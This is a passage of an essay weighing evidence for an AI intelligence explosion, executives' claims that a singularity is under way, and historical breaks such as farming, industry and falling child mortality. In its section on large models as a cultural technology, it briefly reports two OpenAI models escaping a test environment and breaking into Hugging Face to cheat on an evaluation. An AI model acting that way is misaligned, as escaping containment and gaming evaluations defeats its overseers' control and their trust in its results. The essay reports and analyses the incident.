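Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so the unknown number must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. For a rough comparison, the authors use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold, and the authors think even that is too high because the engineers exaggerated.

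The gap is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold each year. At that rate, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7 per cent, so the engineers' answer would put AI above it. But if the true productivity gain was only twofold, the rate is about 4 per cent per point and AI is below the threshold on either estimate. Two-year averages may also hide a recent rise, since newer models seem to help researchers much more than older ones did. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

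Chan and colleagues also write that AI has not yet reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite the same study, so their claim is not independent confirmation.

An acceleration could also begin and then stall if AI can improve only part of the work. Suppose two processes use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them. Even infinite efficiency in that process would only double overall efficiency, and further progress would depend on people improving the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is much better at some parts of research than at others.

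*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the speed of progress alone is a poor guide to whether the self-improvement loop sustains itself. It defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. A system can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be very fast below 1 if the researchers are productive.

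### Evidence from inside the companies

Much of the evidence about automated AI research comes from the companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a fair reason for this, namely that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development. But outsiders cannot check most of the figures, and the companies have commercial reasons to appear advanced.

The figures leave little doubt that AI researchers now use AI heavily. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, describes the same change there. In a chart from the post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) highlights, the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. He guesses that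 staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents worth paying for, but it is weak evidence of how much more they discover.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work AI does by itself. By its count, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, under only high-level human supervision, compared with about 1 per cent early in the year. This is the most direct published measure of automation, but Anthropic was reporting on itself and used its own models to rate the work. Claude's share of the progress may also be smaller than its share of the work if it leads the easier projects.

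OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. More than half of its successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The same weekend, Pachocki published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). His essay suggests that he doesn't think the progress is mostly marketing, but his concern is not a measurement of it.

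The claimed fourfold gain in productivity is hard to interpret because estimates of how much it would speed up overall progress differ widely. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. Its author guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. If he is right, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to twice its earlier pace. He would then expect powerful AI much sooner, but he doubts that the gain is real.

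### Evidence from outside

METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further one per cent improvement took a person about 16 hours, worth about $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for an improvement of about four per cent. The models made only small contributions. They started from code that people had already optimised heavily, which makes the test harder but also closer to real research.

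Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation by comparing an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples it can reach and leaves the higher ones to people. The robot may clear the low branches quickly, so an observer who extrapolated from the first hour would expect far too many apples. Similarly, an agent's first successes are a bad measure of what it will contribute over a year. The comparison does not show that the gains must stop, since a better robot reaches higher. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can finish in hours or days.

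Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Such an acceleration would be expected if automated research had already transformed AI progress, but coding agents such as Claude Code cannot have caused it, because they appeared only in February 2025. Epoch points to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and to the training methods behind them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the acceleration on three measures dominated by programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had too little early data to be decisive.

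Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, looked to some people like a second acceleration. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single case and might owe its strength to an unusually large increase in training compute. The writer Ramez Naam questioned the size of the jump. Anthropic had scored Mythos on internal benchmarks, and the result looked less impressive when Naam rescaled it to match Epoch's public scores. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026), which reports his analysis, warns that he relied on Claude for the rescaling and that at least one score on his graph was wrong. His general point is still a good one, because a company's internal benchmarks may favour what it trains for.

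Even Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion very seriously, describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. The evidence so far fits a feedback loop that is getting stronger but does not yet sustain itself. Forecasters differ on what comes next. In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which combines chips and software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system might still not produce an explosion if r were below 1 or chips were too scarce.

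### What the new vocabulary gained and lost

By September 2026 the leading companies had largely replaced "singularity" with "RSI", for recursive self-improvement, which Willison suspected was OpenAI's "new AGI". These narrower terms made the claim testable. Nobody could test Yudkowsky's 2007 chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers more than one other, because nobody had said how to count improvements. Researchers can now name the measurements that would raise or lower their confidence, although most of the necessary data are still inside a few companies.

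They also changed what the claim was about. Sandberg had seen a common theme in Ulam's remark and Good's argument, a rapid transition after which "the current human condition would be challenged". Three later definitions don't include any change in how people live or die. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues define it as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, keeps the word "singularity" but narrows it to a period of extremely rapid economic growth.

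The new models also give a specific reason not to infer more. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, which are all the feedback loop needs, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could therefore become extraordinarily good at making AI more efficient, and at mathematics and programming, while improving slowly at tasks whose results are hard to check. The researchers consider this more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, though they say a narrow system might discover methods that make AI more capable in general.

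These equations represent people as research labour, and the usual calculation with r assumes that machines have already replaced them. Outside the model, Chan and colleagues expect that an explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, concentrate power in very few hands, or at worst lead to human extinction. These effects do not follow from the value of r. Chan and colleagues also note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

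## Can a singularity be gradual, or already under way?

While researchers were replacing "singularity" with terms they could measure, the heads of AI companies began to use the word to describe the present. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He was blunter on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, saying "We're now, like, in the singularity". He and others used to discuss that moment over lunch without taking it seriously (Zahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*).

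Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had said earlier that the singularity had begun. Electrek (2026) quotes two of his posts from the start of the year, "we have entered the Singularity" and "2026 is the year of the Singularity". On 31 January, according to Fortune (2026), he described a new social network for AI agents as "just the very early stages of the singularity". He announced the singularity again on 22 November, in a post that Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'* reproduces and that ends with "Welcome to the Singularity". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious and spoke in May of the "foothills of the singularity".

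### What Altman and Musk mean

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, complains that none of these executives has defined the term and calls Altman's essay self-contradictory. Altman's essay contains no definition, but it describes a process. AI tools help researchers build better AI, which Altman calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Profits pay for more data centres, and robots may eventually build more robots. People adjust at each step, so someone amazed by a well-written paragraph soon wonders when AI will write a good novel.

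Altman's view is closer to Kurzweil's than Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) suggests in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts this gradual process with the unmistakable break he finds in Kurzweil, but Kurzweil also denied that the singularity was a discrete event. Altman repeats Kurzweil's ideas of smooth exponential progress and a merger of people with machines, which Altman writes in his essay "happens slowly".

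Altman says the 2030s may not be wildly different "in the most important ways", because people will still love their families and swim in lakes. They could do both even if nobody grew old or had to work, so this has little bearing on the human condition. His example of a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago is more relevant. The farmer would think that many of us have fake jobs and are only playing games, since we have plenty of food. Altman hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look "very fake" to us. If they were fake in this sense, people would no longer need to work, however busy they were. But a change that took a thousand years would be far too slow to count as a break, and for the coming decades Altman expects people to find new jobs, as they did after the industrial revolution.

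Musk's meaning is clearer from a long interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in January. "It's called singularity for a reason", he said, adding that he did not know what happens after the event horizon. Vinge used the word in the same sense, and Musk is no more consistent about it than Vinge was, since in the same interview he predicted what would follow. He said that saving for retirement would be pointless in ten or twenty years, because AI and robots would supply whatever people wanted, and he called ageing "an extremely solvable problem". Those would be changes in labour and mortality. He also thought AI could already do half or more of work that involves only information, but inertia kept people in their jobs. By his own account, the human condition had not yet changed when he announced the singularity.

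His announcements are poor evidence. According to Electrek, he expected in 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026.

### A curve that always looks steep

Altman explains why the present feels calm by describing technological progress as one smooth curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

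This is true of an exponential. If something doubles every year, it will rise about a thousand times as much in the next ten years as in the last ten. But the same was true in every earlier year, as Kelly pointed out against Kurzweil and as Altman concedes with the word "always". How steep the curve looks from today therefore cannot show that a break has come.

How abrupt hyperbolic growth looks depends on when it is observed. Take the curve 1/(T − t), which reaches infinity at time T. Twenty years before T, the rise over the next five years is about 1.7 times the rise over the last five. Ten years before T it is three times as large, and six years before T it is eleven times as large. On an exponential curve, this ratio stays constant. Nobody can observe the future rise, but past doubling times also distinguish the two curves, because they shrink on a hyperbolic curve and stay constant on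 an exponential one. One way to tell whether a runaway has begun is therefore to check whether doubling times are getting shorter. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that Altman said in December that progress had accelerated sharply during the year and would probably do so again. Acceleration is relevant to this test, but he was speaking at a trade conference and, in that report, gave no measurements.

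A steady exponential contains no discontinuity, since everything on it follows from the earlier trend. But Altman also suggests that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, which would bend the curve sharply upwards. The curve could still be smooth, as a hyperbola is until the point where it goes to infinity, but people could no longer judge from past progress how gentle the rest would be.

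A gradual process could still transform the human condition, as long as it took no more than about a lifetime. For example, if medicine ended ageing in small steps over forty years, no single year would feel like a turning point.

### Could people inside an explosion notice it?

Perhaps people fail to notice a singularity because they are in the middle of it. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Bostrom's comparison with an astronaut who falls into a black hole. The astronaut crosses the event horizon and can never return, but everything seems the same as before. If a singularity is like that, the normality of daily life is not evidence for or against it. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI.

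In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagined a society of minds running on computers that become faster and faster. If the minds and their virtual surroundings speed up together, a conversation that took a thousand ticks of the inhabitants' clock still takes a thousand. They would notice only that the world outside had slowed down. People outside would see the society speed up until they could no longer follow it. Whether an observer sees an explosion therefore depends partly on whether they are inside or outside the society. Like Vinge, Hutter distinguished thinking faster from thinking better.

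His argument does not support Altman, because human beings today are outside observers. Pregnancy still takes nine months, children still need years to learn to read, and nobody's brain has become faster since 2020. An accelerating machine world would not speed these up, so people could measure its acceleration against them. People would lose that fixed standard only if they moved into the computers themselves, and by then the human condition would already have changed.

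People outside the AI laboratories can still miss what happens inside them. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories might take far longer to transform daily life, since companies have to reorganise their work and people have to decide when to trust the systems. An intelligence explosion could therefore go almost unnoticed for some years, whereas most adults would notice the end of the need to work because their own lives would change.

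### An explosion of many minds

Good and Vinge usually pictured a single machine that surpasses human intelligence. Moltbook, the social network that impressed Musk in January, suggested that a singularity might instead involve many AI agents interacting. Agents posted messages to one another there about topics such as how to automate phones, and at least one complained about its human.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), the sociologist James Evans, the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton and Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue that an intelligence explosion would involve many interacting minds. They think people who imagine a single godlike mind misunderstand what intelligence is. Human intelligence grew through language and institutions as well as better brains, and they expect machine intelligence to grow similarly. As evidence they cite reasoning models,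 which seem to do better on hard problems when their written reasoning resembles an argument among several voices. They expect people and agents to form shifting teams, and the whole system to spread like a city. They conclude that training each model to satisfy its user is not enough, and that such a society will need roles, checks and balances like those that courts and markets provide.

Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum had imagined something similar in *A World of Views* (2014). They described a society of many posthuman intelligences, each with its own worldview that develops through contact with the others.

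The plural view changes the problem of control more than the question of growth. The growth equation doesn't depend on whether the intelligence is in one machine or a million, and the calculations of Chan and colleagues already assume about 20 million automated researchers. A society of agents could set off an intelligence explosion if its joint work made the next generation of agents sufficiently better. Its members could also just talk to each other. Moltbook showed that agents can exchange messages in large numbers, which is far from showing that together they solve problems none of them could solve alone.

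Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas still expect a discontinuity, because they expect a new kind of collective intelligence. It is less clear whether they claim that the human condition would change. If agents did much of the talking and deciding, people would spend more of their lives among partners who are superior or inferior to them rather than equal. Plurality in Arendt's sense would remain, but it might matter less to how the world is run.

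### Large models as a cultural technology

Evans also co-wrote a paper that appears to support the opposite view, with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the statistician Cosma Shalizi. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025, argues that people misunderstand large models when they treat them as budding agents. It describes the models as a new way for people to use what others have written and recorded. It groups them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all collect more information than anyone could hold and pass it on in simplified form. A price, for instance, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product.

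The comparison leads to different questions. People ask who gains from the market, what its summaries leave out, and which laws it needs, rather than when it will become more intelligent than an economist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's description of AI as a "normal technology" is a similar view.

The theory fits the systems of 2026 less well than it fits a model that only predicts human text. Developers now also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the results include new mathematics. Farrell and his co-authors could reply that markets also produce knowledge that no participant had. But a market does not escape from a test environment to cheat on an evaluation, as two OpenAI models did in July when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in does not prove that the models have purposes of their own, since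 they were still pursuing a task that people had set, but it does show that describing such systems as "a way to use other people's writing" leaves out much of what they do.

Evans's two papers are compatible if the explosion is an explosion of institutions, with AI as their new medium. On the view in *Science*, the change might be as large as the one that followed print, even without a runaway. Like literacy, it would not change the human condition in the strict sense.

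### Who gains from the announcement?

James O'Sullivan, who works on digital culture at University College Cork, makes a political objection in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, published in *Noema* in December 2025. In his view, stories about superintelligence give power to those who tell them. If people believe it is inevitable, they ask how to prepare for it instead of whether to build it, and the companies building it seem like the natural source of advice. Both hopeful and frightening stories have this effect, and the harm that existing systems do, for example through surveillance or the automated management of workers, gets less attention.

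Some of the announcements fit his account well. Electrek noted that Musk made his claims about AI while Tesla's sales were falling for a second year, and suspected that he was trying to link the company to the enthusiasm for AI.

A surgeon who profits from an operation may still be right that the patient needs it. Likewise, the executives' motives are a reason to demand better evidence, but they cannot settle whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Not all the executives claim that superintelligence is inevitable, either. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects it soon, but Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that he called the belief in its inevitability "lazy thinking" and rejected a "handover" of society to AI. O'Sullivan could answer that such warnings also flatter the people who issue them.

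I think he is right about inevitability, and Altman's conduct supports him. Nobody past an event horizon can turn back. Yet Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman opposes even a gradual handover of control and wants the companies to treat the next four years differently from the last four. His colleague Greg Brockman said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, so the people running it still have choices.

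O'Sullivan's argument is compatible with a discontinuity but does not require one. It describes a shift of power towards a few companies, and rule by the few is a very old part of human history.

### What would show that "we are in it" is false?

Musk's November post followed a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had guided Claude to the proof. On 23 November, Giella wrote that the work had not been checked. Four days later, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) called the proof machine-verified, which would mean a computer program had confirmed every step. If the proof holds, it is astonishing mathematics and good evidence of a break in technology. VentureBeat concludes that "the threshold has clearly been crossed",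 but adds that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and must interpret the results.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that AI still cannot drive a car under all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about twenty hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this is "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". His example counts against Musk if a superintelligence must exceed people at nearly everything, but it is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because machines do not need to drive to improve AI.

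What would prove Altman and Musk wrong depends on what they mean by "it". If they mean runaway growth, the evidence against them would be that machines had taken over nearly all AI research and, on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software quality still took at least as long as the last. If they mean a point of no return, one successful halt would refute them. Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, notes that OpenAI was able to shut down the models that attacked Hugging Face, though stopping one test is much easier than stopping an industry. Musk's claim about unpredictability would be wrong if forecasts made now for 2030 turned out about as accurate as those made in 2015 for 2020.

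Altman's gentle version is the hardest to refute, because he counts both new wonders and people's boredom with them as signs of a singularity. But he does predict that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He will have been wrong if, in 2040, electricity costs about what it does now and a year of research produces about as much progress as it does now.

The claim that "we are in it" is false today if it means that a break in the human condition has already happened. People everywhere still age, and most still have to work or depend on someone who does. The claim that a break has begun is harder to test, because the rest could take most of a lifetime to follow. It would be false if children born in 2026 grew old and died at roughly the ages their grandparents did, and most of them had to earn a living. Nobody can check that before the end of the century, but death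 rates among eighty-year-olds and the share of adults who rely on neither their own work nor anyone else's should give an indication by about 2050.

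## Have there been comparable breaks in human history?

On 4 November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They had fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population from between the time of Christ and 1958, and it reached infinity on that Friday, which has now passed. Thorstad uses the forecast as a warning against extrapolation. The date was partly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out, and the fit left an uncertainty of five and a half years either way. But the data were real, and the paper is a rare chance to see what happens when something that has grown hyperbolically for centuries approaches its singularity.

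The formula was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. For 1960 it gives 2.8 billion, a little below the actual three billion. For 1993 it gives 5.5 billion, when the actual number was about 5.6 billion. For 2020 it gives 27 billion, more than three times the number of people alive that year.

Von Foerster and his colleagues chose this kind of curve because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might solve its problems better and grow faster. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, by contrast, compete for food, and their growth slows as they multiply. If the growth rate rises roughly in proportion to the number of people, population follows the growth equation from the discussion of Good, with r at about 2. The forecast assumed that population would keep growing as it had for two thousand years, and they recommended preventing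 such growth by cutting the average family to slightly more than two children.

### Why population left the curve

Population growth began to slow about 25 years before the total fell behind the formula. The formula requires growth of 1.7 per cent in 1968 and 2.5 per cent in 1988. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) puts the peak of actual growth at 2.1 per cent, in 1968. Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb* (2024) gives about 1.8 per cent for 1988 and 0.85 per cent for recent years. Because population had run ahead of the curve in the 1960s, it did not fall behind until about 1993, the date given in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), and until then anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the law still held.

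Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Growth was so fast in the 1960s because medicine and better food had cut death rates. Births then fell too, as more children survived, more girls went to school and contraception spread. The average woman had about five children in the early 1960s and has a little over two today. For most of history, a larger food supply had led to a larger population, but by the late twentieth century people in richer countries were having fewer babies. 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* quotes the biologist Joel Cohen as saying that von Foerster's picture was correct exactly when it stopped being correct.

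*Nautilus* reports on an October essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who thinks the mathematics was sound but that it was a mistake to treat a passing stage as a permanent law. He notes that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated from Neolithic trends would have expected the population to reach today's level by the year 1000.

The failure does not refute every hyperbolic forecast, because the curve depended on a particular loop in which more people had more ideas, the ideas produced more food, and the food supported more people. Parents broke the loop by choosing smaller families. The owners of an AI company would have no such reason to stop turning profits into more machines, so the loop might start again with machines in place of people. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

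### One curve or several?

Economists disagree about whether long-run growth followed one accelerating curve or several separate modes. Michael Kremer defended the single curve in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He argued that a population twice as large should make twice as many discoveries, since everyone can use an idea once somebody has it. He found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size from a million years BCE until the recent slowdown. He also tested the theory without relying on the curve, by comparing the Old World with the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas cut off at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have had the most advanced technology by the time Europeans reconnected them, and the regions did rank roughly by size. This is better evidence than the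 curve's fit to population data, although four or five regions are a small sample, and they differed in other ways, such as the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

Roodman studied economic output since 10,000 BCE and added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, to the growth equation. He found that the growth rate was proportional to output raised to the power of about 0.55, which corresponds to r = 1.55. The median year in which output reached infinity in his simulations was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of sixteen years on either side. On the simple version of his curve, world output would rise from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037. That would require average growth of about 11 per cent a year, but the economy has so far grown by about 3 per cent a year.

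Roodman tested his model against history. When he fitted it to the data up to 1700, only about one in twenty simulated histories had as much output in 1820 as the real world. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high given what had come before, and output since 1990 has been surprisingly low. He concluded that the growth of the nineteenth century broke with the past. In his model, the explosion can also turn into a collapse if growth uses up natural resources faster than they recover. Roodman does not expect infinite output, but takes the infinity in the model as a sign that the human economy is unstable, prone to either explosive growth or collapse.

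The alternative to a single hyperbola is a series of steady exponentials, each much faster than the last. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Robin Hanson calls the transition to farming an earlier singularity. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he estimated that world output doubled every 224,000 years under foraging and every 909 years under farming, and would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. His model missed the data by 1.7 per cent on average, while the best hyperbola missed by 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. But his model had eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola of von Foerster's kind has three, so his model should fit better even if history had no separate modes.

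Hanson calculated that if another transition resembled the earlier ones, output would come to double about every two weeks. He based this on three earlier jumps, one of them in the size of animal brains. The industrial part of his model has already performed poorly. In the model, the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode in 2020. By his formula, the world economy should then have been growing at about 5.5 per cent a year, halfway between the two modes' rates, but actual growth was little more than half that.

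In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Ben Garfinkel found the evidence for the single-curve hypothesis weak, partly because the ancient data are poor. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so researchers estimate the population and multiply it by an income near subsistence, which Roodman puts at $400 a year. The resulting series mostly tracks population. It cannot show whether farmers lived better than foragers, because the researchers assumed that they did not. Garfinkel also collected radiocarbon evidence that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. In a reply, Roodman agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but said this does not rule out a singularity, because a new mode of growth that doubles output every few weeks could soon give way to one that doubles it in seconds.

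Recent work makes a single law even less likely. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko uses population data up to 2023 and finds that growth was roughly exponential at first and became hyperbolic only from about 1700. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev says that von Foerster's curve fits extraordinarily well from 1600 to the middle of the twentieth century. If the law held for only three or four centuries, it describes growth during the rise of modern industry and is little guide to the ten thousand years before it.

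### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus asked what would have to be true for computers to make growth accelerate without limit, and looked for signs of this in recent statistics.

His answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, the same quantity that matters in the dispute over chips and AI researchers. If cheap computing can replace workers and ordinary machinery easily enough, firms will spend a growing share of their budgets on it. Capital's share of national income should then rise towards 100 per cent, and productivity should grow faster and faster. If substitution is hard, computing becomes cheap and abundant but shrinks as a share of the economy, and the parts that improve slowly limit overall growth. The same can happen with consumer spending. If a product's price halves and people buy only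 a third more of it, they spend less on it than before.

Most of his tests were negative. Productivity growth in the United States was not accelerating. Capital's share of income was rising, as the hypothesis predicts, but so slowly that a singularity would be about a century away if such trends continued. He concluded that it was not near. His data end before the current AI boom, and trends can change, so his results are more useful as a baseline than as a forecast. Anyone can repeat his tests with public figures, which is not true of most measurements of AI research inside companies.

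### Farming: many more people, no better off

These curves don't show how people lived. About four million people were alive in 10,000 BCE and about a billion in 1800, so farming and the societies it supported multiplied the population roughly 250 times. The table compares growth with a few facts about individual lives. The older figures are rough.

| | Foragers | Farmers before industry | World today |
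|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of world output | 224,000 years | 909 years | about 19 years |
| Children who die before adulthood | nearly half | nearly half | about 4% |
| Life expectancy at birth | 21–37 years | about 29 years (world, 1800) | about 73 years |
| Adults who can read | none | about 12% (world, 1820) | about 87% |

The figures for child deaths before industry come from Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson's *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation* (2013), which compared 20 foraging peoples with 43 historical populations. In both groups, about a quarter of babies died in their first year. The range for foragers' life expectancy comes from Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan's *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (2007), which used data on peoples anthropologists had studied in recent times. These peoples may differ from ancient ones, since most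 live on land that farmers did not want.

Farmers may also have worked more. Mark Dyble and colleagues (2019) recorded the daily activities of the Agta in the Philippines, some of whom forage while others grow rice. Those who mainly farmed worked about thirty hours a week, compared with about twenty for those who mainly foraged. Early farmers also seem to have been less healthy. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) studied the bones and DNA of 167 ancient Europeans and found that, after accounting for genetic differences, Neolithic people were on average nearly four centimetres shorter than the foragers before them. Disease and poor diet in childhood are likely causes.

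So the growth rate of the economy rose about 250-fold without making the average person live longer or lose fewer children, because the extra food that farmers produced from each piece of land went to feed extra people. The growth was also too slow to notice. An economy that doubles every 909 years grows by about 5 per cent over a farmer's sixty-year life, far less than harvests varied from one year to the next.

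Farming changed how people lived, whether or not it improved their lives. In Arendt's terms, it enlarged the durable world, since people who stay in one place can build houses and store grain for years. It also made kings, armies and large-scale slavery possible. But people still had to labour, and foragers had also made lasting things. Some foragers, such as the peoples of the north-west coast of America, had settled villages and slaves.

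Farming fails the working test most clearly on speed, because it did not reach most people within about one lifetime. It took several thousand years to spread across Europe from south-east to north-west, at roughly a kilometre a year, and it began independently in other parts of the world at different times. In some places arriving farmers displaced the foragers within a few generations, so a local person might have lived through the end of a way of life, but most people experienced no such moment.

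### Industry changed growth and lives, but at different times

Industrialization was often bad for ordinary people at first. Life expectancy at birth in Manchester and Liverpool in the 1840s was below thirty, compared with about forty for England as a whole. In 1870, full-time workers in industrial countries still typically worked sixty hours a week or more; they now work about forty. Health improved greatly, but later. South Korean women born in 1996 were about twenty centimetres taller than those born a century earlier. World life expectancy rose only from about 29 years in 1800 to about 32 in 1900, but has since risen to about 73.

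That delay is a reason not to infer changes in human life from a growth curve. In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), the demographer Samuel Preston compared countries' incomes with their life expectancy in different decades. At the same income, a country in the 1960s had a much longer life expectancy than one in the 1930s. He estimated that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the gain in life expectancy over those thirty years. Much of the rest came from things that even poor countries could afford, such as vaccines, insecticides and better hygiene. Economic growth had helped to pay for the science behind them, but a country could gain longer lives without growing first.

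Farming accelerated growth but left mortality much as it had been, while medicine cut mortality in countries whose economies had hardly begun to grow. Even if a forecast that AI will make output double every year is right, we can't infer from it whether the AI economy would resemble the case of farming or that of medicine.

The fall in child deaths comes closer to passing the working test than anything else in recorded history. In 1950 about one in four of the world's children died before the age of fifteen. Today about one in twenty-five does, so a woman who is now 76 has lived through most of the change. The fall reached nearly every country and would be hard to reverse, although it depends on people continuing to vaccinate children and keep water clean.

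The fall in child deaths is not quite a comparable break, because it did not change anything that had held for every life, as an end to ageing would. Gurven and Kaplan found that foragers who survived childhood most commonly died at about seventy. Some people have always lived to be old and seen all their children grow up, and the fall in child deaths gave most people a life that only the lucky used to have. The risk of losing a child was universal, since queens faced it as well as peasants, but it has become smaller without disappearing. Even so, the fall in child deaths shows that a medical change can reach most of humanity within one lifetime, without any machine more intelligent than a person.

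### Was the long nineteenth century the singularity?

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who describes large AI models as a cultural technology, argued in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a post on his website Bactra, that the singularity has already happened. He identified it with the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and wrote that it "was over by the close of 1918". The argument is serious, although he called it a "semi-crank pet notion".

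Shalizi found all the supposed marks of a singularity in the nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially in ways that even geniuses could not predict. Railways and telegraphs abolished old limits of distance and time. People embraced a fusion with machines. Vast systems that no individual controlled, such as the market and modern bureaucracies, came to process information and direct people's lives. These systems keep absorbing more of the world, although they are not intelligent in the way people are.

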